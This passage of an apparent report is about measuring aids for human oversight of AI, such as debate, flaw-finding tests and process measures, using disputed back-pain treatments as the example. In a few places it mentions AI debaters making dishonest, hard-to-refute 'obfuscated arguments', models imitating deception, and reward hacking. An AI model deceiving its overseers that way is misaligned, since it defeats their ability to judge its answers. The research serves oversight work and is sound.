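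The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 of the judges. Another 80 judges questioned a single adviser instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

A final accuracy of 57.6% (53 right answers out of 92) is weak evidence for debate on its own, because random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Who changed their minds is stronger evidence, and an earlier study with more data found a similar pattern.

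*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. They completed 448 sessions with two copies of GPT-4o debating each other and 448 with a single adviser, and could ask questions in both kinds of session.

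| Study and aid | Judgements | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 35 | 11 |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 41 | 44 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 45 | 15 |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 448 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 46 | 31 |

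The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. In both studies, judges corrected no more of their wrong answers after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, but they abandoned far fewer of their right ones.

Debate also changed fewer judgements overall, about a quarter in each study, compared with 43% and 37% after a session with one adviser. On a question without an answer key, an evaluator would see only this lower rate of change and couldn't tell whether debate had protected people's good answers or had just left them with the answers they started with.

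Some of the benefit may come from hearing both sides, even if they don't respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave a judge model separate arguments for each answer, with no rebuttals. The judge was about as accurate as it was with debates, at around 77%. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge gained little from them. If the benefit comes mostly from the information in the arguments, a doctor who has already read both sides of the injection dispute may gain less from a debate than Carro's judges, most of whom probably knew little about the subjects being debated.

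Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without giving them any prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An evaluator who tests an aid on AI overseers to save money therefore can't assume the result will hold for people.

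This study's answer key also has a weakness, because the researchers took the true statements from specialist sources but did not ask domain experts to verify the pairs. Even questions that look settled need checking before they go into a key. According to both statements in one pair, for example, the pandemic halted work on imaging black holes in 2020, and they differ mainly on whether a perceived lack of progress was also to blame.

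### Public controversy and expert disagreement

The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but experts could check them against published research. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for sceptical judges (62.0% to 69.0%) and for mainstream ones (64.2% to 71.1%). This is good evidence that debate can help people with opposed beliefs when a correct answer exists, but it doesn't show what happens when experts disagree.

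Back pain has both kinds of controversy. Many patients may believe that a worn disc on a scan must be causing their pain, while specialists know it may not be. An evaluator could test a debate about that belief much as Rahman and colleagues tested theirs. The same test would not work for whether a patient should have an injection, because the specialists who would write the answer key disagree.

Carro and colleagues avoided questions without an objective answer because they reasoned that a change of mind on such a question would not necessarily mean better judgement. Their results and Rahman's therefore apply directly only to questions that experts could settle.

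### How far a procedure favours the truth

A single adviser's effect on accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 study, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in 37% when the adviser argued against it. The researchers assigned the two positions about equally often. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, and judges had responded to the arguments in the same way, their accuracy would have been

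0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37 = 79%

This is better than the 70% they achieved with debate. An adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time would beat debate on this measure, even though the adviser would still easily mislead people when wrong.

As with sandwiching, people can score well simply by copying an accurate AI system. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that gives no credit for this, the agent score difference:

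ASD = log *t* − log *f*

Here *t* is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *f* is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one in a separate session. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the score, ln *t* − ln *f*, is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything the AI argues, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. A positive score means that an AI trying to persuade the judge does better by telling the truth.

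Because the logarithm becomes infinite at a probability of zero, the experiments used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*). A small model, GPT-4o mini, judged stronger models' answers to 100 school mathematics problems.

| Procedure | ASD, squared-error version | *t* − *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge decides without hearing any argument | 1.24 | 0.62 |
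| Judge reads one argument and cannot ask questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Judge questions a single adviser, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate was far better than a single adviser but only slightly better than no argument. Comparing debate only with the single adviser would have made debate look much more useful. The study was also small, and it used one judge model and easy questions.

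We can apply the same measure to the COVID-19 results by treating the share of judges who ended up with an answer as that answer's probability. Then *t* − *f* is 0.84 − 0.63 = 0.21 for the single adviser and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for debate. Debate gave truth the greater advantage, although a mostly honest adviser would have left people better informed than debate did. That advantage matters most to an overseer who can't tell how honest the adviser is.

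An evaluator must know which answer is true to calculate the score. If the two answers are "inject" and "do not inject", the score shows only which side the procedure favours, and its sign reverses when the evaluator switches answer keys. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure may do well in their tests only because the questions have known answers. Their measure also depends on models imitating deception realistically when told to argue for a falsehood.

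### Planted errors and the real flaw

An evaluator could plant an error by taking an AI-written summary of the BMJ review and swapping its two ablation results, so that the larger benefit appears in the trials where the treating doctor did not know which treatment was real. The evaluator would then ask overseers whether the summary is sound. One overseer might notice the swap and reject the summary. Another might reject it because they distrust ablation, and would get the same mark without having found the error.

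*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that can tell these two overseers apart. It contains correct and flawed answers in medicine, surgery, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, and most of the flawed answers come with an expert's description of the error. One score measures how well someone distinguishes correct answers from flawed ones, and another counts how often they name the same flaw as the expert.

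| Material | Judge | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Real flaw named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | Best AI model | 0.94 | 80 |
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 0.55 | 34 |
| Answers about surgery, sentence by sentence | Best AI model | 0.94 | 82 |
| Answers about surgery, sentence by sentence | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94 | 85 |
| Arguments about code with a correct verdict but faulty reasons | Best AI model | Not applicable | 40 |
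| Arguments about code with a correct verdict but faulty reasons | Human experts | Not applicable | 26 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge rejects sound answers or accepts flawed ones. Judges with similar F1 scores can still differ in how well they name the flaw. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw.

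The programming task is closest to a real medical dispute. Its arguments gave the wrong reasons for the right verdict, and both people and models usually missed the flaw. In the injection dispute, one side may have the better advice and still support it with a bad argument. An overseer who checks an argument for errors only when they doubt its conclusion would miss this.

Tests that use known errors also have limits. Models made the errors in the medical set unprompted, but in several other sets people or models inserted them deliberately, and Recchia and colleagues warn that inserted errors may differ from those of a deceptive system. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw. Expert reviewers approved only 222 of the 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use, so the results exclude the other 97, which probably include some cases on which clinicians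 would disagree.

An evaluator can also use planted errors to estimate how many genuine ones overseers have missed, provided both kinds are about equally hard to find. Suppose the evaluator plants 40 errors in a set of trial summaries, and overseers find 30 of them along with 15 genuine errors. If their detection rate is 75% for both kinds, there were about 15 / 0.75 = 20 genuine errors, and they missed about five. If genuine errors are harder to spot and overseers find only half of them, they missed 15.

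### Pooled readings of spine images

One simple aid is to have several readers interpret a scan independently and let the majority decide. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues tested this on two collections of spine images in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018). The readers were chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists.

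| | Radiographs | MR images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 | 300, in three sets of 100 |
| Readers | 13, who each read all the images | 14, with four or five for each set |
| Findings to detect | Infection, cancer, fracture, inflammation, and defects or slips of a vertebra | Infection, cancer, fracture, and herniated discs or narrowed canals affecting a nerve |
| Answer key | Clinical findings, with laboratory results or further scans where available | Two experts who read the images, with a third to settle disagreements |
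| Share abnormal by the key | 17% | 31%, or 57% if doubtful nerve involvement counts |

The researchers compared each group's majority vote with its average member. They scored both by Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images that readers detect plus the share of normal images that they recognise, minus 1. On the radiographs, they drew 250 groups of readers at each size from three to nine, and every group scored higher than its average member. Groups of three and five did clearly better than their average member on normal images, but their gain on abnormal ones could have been due to chance. On the MR images, all 24 groups of three scored higher than their average member.

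The radiograph key includes evidence from outside the image, so it can expose a mistake that all the readers share. The MR key comes from people who looked at the same images and probably learned similar rules. Suppose they all follow the mistaken rule from the previous section, which is right on 80% of images, and each reader again departs from it on 10%. A majority of three would then depart from it on only 2.8%.

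| | Agreement with the experts (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90.0 | 74.0 |
| Majority of three | 97.2 | 78.3 |
| Uplift | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Voting removes accidental slips but not the shared mistake, and scoring against the experts' key overstates the improvement. The radiograph results make it less likely that shared habits explain the whole gain on the MR images. This check is imperfect because two specialists had confirmed that each radiograph's abnormality was detectable, so that collection also lacked cases that the image could not settle.

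The two MR experts disagreed on six of the 300 images. Kurvers and colleagues found similar results after removing those six, which is reassuring about the average, although removing 2% of the images could hardly have changed it. Six images are also too few to show whether voting helps on disputed images.

The MR key is more uncertain than six disagreements suggest. Counting cases with doubtful nerve involvement as abnormal changed the label of about 26% of the images. Voting helped whether or not these cases were counted as abnormal. But neither collection tested whether readers could tell which worn disc was causing a patient's pain.

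When three readers differed in skill by more than about 0.17 on Youden's index, the best reader did better than the vote. An evaluator could use settled images to identify the best reader, then rely on that reader for disputed images. As with an aid, the evaluator would have to infer that whoever does best on fractures and infections will also do best where experts disagree.

### When uplift is likely to carry over

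An aid's uplift on settled questions is most likely to carry over to disputed ones if the aid helps for the same reason on both. For example, a prompt that reminds overseers to check whether a trial had a sham group should be as useful in a disputed field as in a settled one. An aid that recalls textbook answers will score well on settled questions, but disputed questions have no comparable answers for it to recall.

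Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps a weak judge when the AI critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator can check this condition on fractures by scoring the critic and the judge separately. Injections have no accepted answer key, so the evaluator has to assume that the critic is still better there.

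The overseer's ability also matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) weakened a judge model by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Giving the first debater an extra turn to answer its opponent improved the weakened judge's accuracy, but preliminary tests with the normal judge had found no benefit. Uplift measured among medical students may therefore overstate how much a debate would help experienced pain doctors, even on the same questions.

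On disputed questions, both debaters may also be able to argue without lying. In the supersonic debate, one side had to deny that a working airliner existed, which gave the other a specific falsehood to expose. In a debate about injections, one side could point out that all twelve intervals in the review's main results include zero, and the other could object that the review grouped a treatment at 42°C with one at 80°C. Both statements are accurate, so neither side benefits from the supposed difficulty of lying, and the more persuasive debater may win.

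An evaluator can partly test whether a benefit on settled questions carries over to open ones by grouping the settled questions according to how much experts agreed before the answers were known. Suppose the answer key comes from clinical findings, and five experts answered each question before those findings were available. If the aid's uplift is 12 points where all five agreed, 11 where four did and 10 where three did, there is some reason to expect a benefit on open questions. There is little reason to expect one if the uplift falls from 12 to 6 to 0.

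Questions that once divided experts and now have an answer would make an even better test. The evaluator could give overseers only the results of small early trials of a treatment, ask them to predict what a larger trial found, and score their predictions against its result. That result may be in an AI aid's training data, so it would have to be published after the model was trained. The questions researchers have settled may also have been easier than those still open.

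### Splitting a dispute into checkable claims

An evaluator can reduce the need for this inference by breaking a disputed question into smaller ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a related idea from AI training that combines answers to easier subquestions into an answer to a hard one. In the injection dispute, anyone can look up the answers to some of the subquestions.

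One comes from the complaint in the *Multisociety Response to The BMJ Publications on Interventional Spine Procedures* that the reviewers misread the entry test of a neck-ablation trial. To test an aid on this claim, an evaluator could give overseers the review's supplementary table and the trial report, then ask two questions:

1. Did the reviewers record the entry test correctly?
2. If they did not, would correcting it change the pooled estimate of pain relief?

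Overseers can answer the first question by comparing the two documents. The answer to the second is no, because the trial was not in the pooled estimate. The second question tests judgement better. An overseer who dismisses the whole review because of the mistake has concluded more than the mistake justifies, and an aid that only looks for errors might encourage that.

The societies had not checked every record and wondered whether there were other errors. An evaluator could check a random sample, which would address that suspicion better than arguing over one trial. If 60 sampled entries contained no errors, the error rate would probably be below 5%.

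Small improvements on separate claims can add up. If a conclusion depends on five factual claims and an overseer judges each correctly 80% of the time, they get all five right 33% of the time, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If an aid raises their accuracy on each claim to 90%, they get all five right 59% of the time.

Some claims cannot be checked yet. No existing document can confirm the societies' belief that doctors can select the patients who will benefit from injections. Even overseers who judge every factual claim correctly still have to decide whether an uncertain benefit is worth the burden and the rare risk of paralysis. An evaluator can report the uplift on the factual claims and show how the aid changed the final recommendations, without scoring those recommendations as right or wrong.

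Splitting also works poorly when an error is hard to locate. If one of the review's 132 trials contained a decisive mistake, an overseer who checked ten at random would have less than an 8% chance of finding it. In a debate, the opposing AI should point the overseer to the right trial. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the known problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater makes a dishonest argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Later debate rules have made progress on this problem, but an evaluator who plants only errors that are easy to locate won't find out whether an aid is vulnerable to it.

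## Judging how the decision was made

When nobody can say whether a recommendation is right, an evaluator can still score how the overseer reached it, including whether they read the trial report, considered the alternatives and asked what the patient wanted. Such a score is called a process measure. It can also be fairer than judging a decision by its outcome, because a sound decision can turn out badly. For example, an operation may be a good choice for a patient even though 8% of people die from it.

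### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can separate the quality of a decision from its result. They gave 20 students short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version of the case the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

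The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many said they had repeated their earlier answer.

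Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the thinking but did not tell them to ignore the results. Afterwards, they asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. So did four students who believed they had not taken the results into account.

A death might reasonably lower someone's opinion of a physician if it suggested that the physician lacked surgical skill or ignored a warning sign. A later experiment ruled this out by telling its 29 participants that someone else performed the operation and that the physician knew nothing beyond what they had read. The bias shrank but was still 2.9 points on a 60-point scale. It was almost 10 points on the same scale for bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the result reveals nothing about the person who placed the bet. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023),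 a preregistered replication with 692 people, confirmed the effect found in the first experiment.

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be informative when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision maker knew, or when a series of similar cases shows how likely each result was. But an evaluator who asks experts to review individual decisions shouldn't tell them what happened to the patients.

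### Structure, process and outcome

Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of health care, proposed in 1966 that evaluators could look at structure, process or outcome. Health services still use this division (Alves, Vera and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical care standards for the management of low back pain*), and it also fits oversight aids.

| | In health care | For an overseer judging back-pain advice |
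|---|---|---|
| Structure | The setting, staff and equipment | Time to read, and access to the trial reports |
| Process | The care that clinicians give and patients receive | Checking the evidence and asking about the patient's goals |
| Outcome | The effect on the patient's health | The patient's later pain and function |

An oversight aid most directly affects how a decision is made, and an evaluator can measure this process on the day of the decision. But someone has to decide what a good process includes, and people who disagree about a treatment may disagree about that too.

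### Checklists for guidelines

An overseer who must choose between conflicting guidelines might first ask which one was developed more carefully. The usual tool is AGREE II, a checklist of 23 items. An appraiser scores each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Domain | Items | Example of what the appraiser looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | A specific health question |
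| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Members from all the relevant professions |
| Rigour of development | 8 | A systematic search, and a clear link from evidence to advice |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific, unambiguous recommendations |
| Applicability | 4 | Help with putting the advice into practice |
| Editorial independence | 2 | A record of competing interests and how the group dealt with them |

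Each domain gets a percentage:

domain score = (points given − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Two appraisers scoring three items can give between 6 and 42 points in total. If they give 33, the domain score is (33 − 6)/(42 − 6) = 75%. Finally, the appraisers rate the guideline's overall quality and say whether they would recommend using it.

AGREE II scores guidelines in six domains but has no official pass mark. Corp, Mansell and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence-based treatment recommendations for neck and low back pain across Europe*, called a guideline high quality if it scored at least 70% for rigour and 50% in every other domain. Seven of the 17 guidelines they assessed passed. *An Overview and Quality Assessment of European National Guidelines*, a review of hip guidelines, required an average above 70% across all six domains. A guideline with 60% for rigour and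 excellent presentation could pass the second test and fail the first.

A more serious limitation is that the items mostly reward clear reporting. According to *A review of the quality of current diabetes clinical practice guidelines*, an item earns 1 point when the guideline gives little or no information and 7 when the reporting is exceptional. A panel can therefore score well by explaining a choice clearly, even if its critics reject that choice. For example, a high score would do little to resolve the criticisms of the BMJ guideline on spinal injections.

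| Criticism | What AGREE II asks | Could the guideline still score well? |
|---|---|---|
| The review pooled unlike treatments | Whether the guideline describes the limits of its evidence | Yes, if it explains the grouping |
| The panel compared injections with a sham, not usual care | Whether the advice follows from the evidence | Yes, because either comparison can support a recommendation |
| The panel had too few interventional specialists | Whether all relevant professions took part | It depends on how many the appraiser thinks are enough |
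| The reviewers misread a trial | No item requires appraisers to recheck trial records | Yes |

The final question, on whether to recommend the guideline, lets appraisers bring in their own view of the treatment. The American rehabilitation physicians concluded that the BMJ guideline would harm patients. They may be right, but the 23 items can't establish this because it is a claim about injections.

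Appraisers also disagree with each other. Gianola, Bargeri and colleagues (2022), in *More than one third of clinical practice guidelines on low back pain*, found 23 guidelines that at least three review teams had scored. Using the intraclass correlation described earlier, they reported almost perfect agreement for 13 of them. But that figure measures the reliability of the teams' average scores. A reader usually has only one team's scores, and the same results show almost perfect reliability for a single team's scores on only three guidelines.

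Agreement was lowest, at 0.14, for a 2013 guideline from the American Society of Interventional Pain Physicians. The middle half of its scores for editorial independence spanned 78 percentage points. Appraisers may have disagreed about whether a society can be independent when it judges procedures that its own members perform. Only four teams scored this guideline, so the estimate is very imprecise.

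GRADE, the system behind the BMJ panel's certainty ratings, focuses more closely on the evidence itself and requires a panel to explain why it lowered its confidence and how it got from the evidence to its advice. The panel must still decide which comparison matters and how much patients mind the burden of treatment. Even with the same supporting information, people can grade a recommendation differently. *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery* reports a pilot study of 191 statements from four surgical guidelines, in which independent reviewers disagreed with the guideline's grade on 38% to 74% of the statements. This result may not apply to GRADE, since guideline groups use many grading schemes.

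These tools are useful for rejecting a guideline whose authors did no proper search or hid their funding, and an aid that helps overseers spot such failings is worth having. But Corp and colleagues needed a separate category, "inconsistent", for treatments on which high-quality guidelines contradict each other. An overseer faced with two such guidelines needs more than the checklist to judge between them.

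### Decision-quality instruments

For some decisions, the right choice depends on the patient. Karen Sepucha and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital have developed questionnaires that measure whether patients understood their options and received treatment that fitted their goals. Sepucha and Feibelmann (2013), in *Treatments for Spinal Stenosis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide*, explain the version for people with a narrowed spinal canal. It produces three scores:

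- **Knowledge.** The patient answers 12 factual questions, and the score is the percentage correct.
- **Concordance.** This is the share of patients whose treatment matched what they wanted.
- **Decision process.** The patient reports whether a clinician offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons, and asked for their preference.

According to the guide's answer key, surgery brings faster relief, but after several years the results are about the same with or without it. Of 100 people who have surgery, 65 have less pain a year later, and 5 have a serious complication within a month. Given these facts, someone who can't work and needs relief soon might choose surgery, while someone who fears complications and can manage the pain might decline it. Both would get full marks for knowledge and concordance.

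The instruments can detect the effect of a decision aid, such as a booklet or video that explains the options. *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument* (Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues, 2012) tested the version for herniated discs. Patients who had seen a decision aid scored 55% for knowledge, compared with 38% for those who had not. American Medical News (2012) reported that 53% of patients who had seen the aid knew that the pain usually gets better without surgery, compared with only 13% of those who had not. These figures come from patient surveys, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

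Treatment matched the goals of 78% of the patients. Among them, 13% regretted the decision, compared with 39% of the rest. This suggests that patients care whether treatment matches their goals, although a patient who recovers badly may also regret a choice that suited them at the time.

#### How concordance can mislead

The simplest way to measure concordance is to ask patients which treatment they want and check whether they got it. Patients who are unsure count as a mismatch. The other way is to have patients rate the importance of each goal from 0 to 10, then fit a statistical model that predicts surgery from those ratings. Patients count as a match if their predicted chance of surgery was above 50% and they had it, or if their chance was lower and they did not.

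Mass General's *Decision Quality* explains that the model learns from the treatments patients received. A clinic can therefore score high even when patients' goals had no influence on their treatment. Suppose a clinic operates on 90 of 100 patients without asking what they want. The patients' goals don't predict who has surgery, so the model gives everyone about a 90% chance. The 90 who had surgery all count as matches, and the clinic scores 90%.

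An aid that steered nearly everyone towards one treatment could raise concordance in the same way, so the evaluator should check whether patients' goals predicted their treatment before trusting the score. In some areas they didn't. For example, Mass General reports that patients who felt strongly about not being cut open were just as likely to have heart bypass surgery as those who did not.

#### A contested answer key for knowledge

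The instrument has an answer key for factual questions, though not for the choice itself. The stenosis guide counts "yes" as the correct answer to whether shots of pain medicine into the back can help some people. A patient who had read the BMJ guideline might answer "no" and lose credit. Many clinicians would also now dispute the guide's answer of "no" to whether addiction or dependence is a common side effect of narcotic pain medicine.

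These two answers make little difference to the total, because each is one part of a longer question and together they are worth 0.45 of the 12 points (just under 4%). An evaluator can leave them out and see whether the result changes. The choice of questions matters more. Mass General asked patients and clinicians to pick the three most important facts about herniated discs, and 27% of patients picked the fact that normal activities won't make the disc worse, compared with 58% of clinicians. An aid that taught patients what they most wanted to know could score poorly on a test built around clinicians' priorities.

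The version for spinal stenosis also needs more testing. Mass General's *Decision Quality Instruments* lists it as version 1.0, which means its developers checked whether patients understood the questions but have not published field tests of its reliability.

#### Informed decisions and later results

In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, Valentine, Cha and colleagues (2021) used short versions of the instruments to survey people who had already had surgery at four American hospitals. They called a decision informed and patient-centred if the patient passed the knowledge test and clearly preferred surgery.

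| | Spine surgery | Hip or knee replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 241 | 405 |
| Passed the knowledge test (%) | 60 | 83 |
| Clearly preferred surgery (%) | 67 | 84 |
| Both (%) | 41 | 70 |
| Discussion with the surgeon, score out of 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The spine patients reported better discussions with their surgeons but knew less than the joint patients, even though they needed only two correct answers out of five to pass and the joint patients needed three. An evaluator should therefore not substitute one process measure for another. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (2026) quotes definitions that separate the quality of a decision (an informed choice that fits the patient's values) from the process of discussing it.

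Pass marks can also differ for the same test. A Danish trial in people with severe hip or knee arthritis, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (2026), used this kind of measure as its main outcome. It required a score above 60% on the five knowledge questions, which on a strict reading means at least four correct answers rather than three.

Valentine and colleagues also found that joint patients whose decisions were informed and patient-centred gained more physical function than the others. Spine patients who met the same standard gained less than those who did not, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that the spine result may be due to sampling, because everyone in the study had surgery. An earlier study that also included people who chose other treatments found a strong positive relationship.

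The spine result means that an evaluator can't assume a better score will lead to better recovery, but it doesn't show that informing patients harms them. The case for these instruments is stronger if patients have a right to understand their options and choose for themselves, whatever the outcome. That argument applies to decisions that depend on the patient's values, but it doesn't help an overseer decide whether an injection works.

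### National care standards

Health agencies also turn guidelines into standards, which are short lists of what clinicians should do, with indicators to measure whether they do it. Alves and colleagues found three such standards for low back pain. All three advise against imaging the spine unless the clinician suspects a serious cause, but their indicators measure imaging differently.

| | UK (2017) | Canada (2019) | Australia (2022) |
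|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Acute or chronic pain, or sciatica | Acute pain | New acute episodes |
| Structure, process and outcome indicators | 7, 7 and 4 | 1, 10 and 2 | 6, 6 and 0 |
| What the imaging indicator covers | Inappropriate imaging | All imaging | Appropriate imaging |
| Opioids | Not for chronic pain without sciatica | Not routinely, but sometimes for severe pain | Only for carefully selected patients |

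No standard has an indicator for patients who needed a scan and didn't get one. An aid could therefore look successful while making clinicians miss serious disease. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients need a scan:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a scan and had one | 8 | 4 |
| Needed a scan and did not have one | 2 | 6 |
| Had a scan without needing one | 22 | 8 |
| All scans | 30 | 12 |
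| Share of scans that were needed | 27% | 33% |

With the aid, inappropriate scans and total scans fall, and the share of scans that were needed rises. The aid would appear to help by any of these measures, even though it tripled the number of missed scans. The three standards agree on when to scan, so expert disagreement doesn't cause this problem. Adding an indicator for missed scans would fix it.

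Other differences are harder to remove. The UK standard rules out spinal injections for back pain without sciatica but allows radiofrequency denervation, another name for ablation, for people who meet its criteria. The BMJ panel strongly recommended against that treatment. A clinician who followed the UK standard exactly would get full marks from an assessor using that standard but lose marks with one using the BMJ recommendation. Some differences between the standards don't reflect a dispute. The advice on opioids varies partly because the UK statement concerns chronic pain and the Canadian one concerns acute pain.

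Some process indicators also depend on what clinicians write down. One Australian indicator is the proportion of patients with assessment findings in their medical records. Software that drafts the record could raise this figure even if the clinician examined the patient no more carefully than before.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, studied oversight of an AI system directly. They built g-AMIE, which questions patients by text but leaves medical advice to a physician. After each conversation, it writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

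The study used 60 invented cases, each with a known diagnosis and recommended next steps:

1. Actors played each patient three times: with g-AMIE, with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote the same kinds of document.
2. Twenty more experienced physicians acted as overseers. They didn't know whether a person or the AI had conducted the conversation.
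3. Nineteen other physicians rated the conversation, the notes before and after editing, and the overseer's decision. They scored the notes on a five-point scale for completeness, accuracy and readability. AI graders also compared the diagnoses and plans with the known answers.

| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed diagnosis correct (%) | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
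| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably (%) | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits (%) | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Overseer's edits did not improve the diagnoses (%) | 93.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

The AI did better than both groups of clinicians. The clinicians were using an unfamiliar procedure without training, as Vedadi and colleagues stress, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they do their ordinary work.

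The last row matters more for oversight. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%. Yet the overseers believed that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed a clinically important change. The raters judged the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In most of the others, they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly.

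An evaluator who counted edits, or asked physicians whether they had corrected something important, would have concluded that oversight was working well. The known diagnoses make that hard to believe here, but a disputed case would have no known diagnosis to check against. Some edits may still have been useful in ways the ratings missed. Overseers corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care, and they may have been writing for different readers than the raters had in mind. Edits could also improve g-AMIE's diagnoses less, because those diagnoses were better to begin with.

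The study can't show how much the oversight screen helped, because no physicians reviewed the cases without it. Comparing the notes before and after editing shows only what the physician added to the AI's work.

It also raises a doubt about the rating scales. Vedadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters stopped agreeing on the quality of emergency doctors' notes once scribes were writing them. They suspect something similar happened in their own study. Raters may rely on habits, such as preferring short notes, that make sense only when a doctor wrote them. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. The researchers found no significant correlation between length and ratings but could not rule out an effect on completeness.

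### A reasoning rubric for disputed cases

Raters can also score the overseer's argument. For a spinal injection, a rubric might give one point for each of these steps:

1. The overseer states whether a claimed benefit is relative to a sham or to usual care.
2. They give the size of the benefit and its uncertainty.
3. They consider whether the patients in the trials resemble this one.
4. They record what the patient wants and what risk the patient would accept.
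5. They compare the injection with at least one alternative.
6. They name a finding that would change their recommendation.

A doctor who recommends the injection and one who advises against it could both score 6. The evaluator should remove the recommendation before raters see the argument, since people may find reasoning more convincing when they agree with its conclusion. Raters could often guess the recommendation anyway, so the evaluator could also recruit raters from both pain clinics and general medicine and compare their scores for each step. If pain specialists give credit for step 3 and internists don't, scoring that step depends on the original dispute.

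### Better reasons without better choices

An AI could write all six steps for the overseer, who would paste them in, score 6 and make the same decision as before. This is the most damaging objection to scoring written reasons, because language models are good at producing plausible explanations.

One reply is to test whether a better reasoning score still goes with better decisions when people use the aid. The evaluator can do this on settled questions. In an invented example, overseers without an aid usually score 3 out of 6, and those who score 3 are right 65% of the time. The few who score 5 are right 80% of the time. With the aid, the typical score rises to 5:

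| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reasoning score | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy expected from the unaided results | 65% | 80% |
| Actual accuracy | 65% | 66% |

A high score used to identify overseers who had thought the case through, but now it mostly identifies those who used the aid. Scores did correlate with accuracy among unaided overseers, so an evaluator who validated the rubric only on them would have missed the problem. Even if a rubric's scores track accuracy among aided overseers on settled questions, they may not on disputed ones, for the same reasons that uplift may not carry over.

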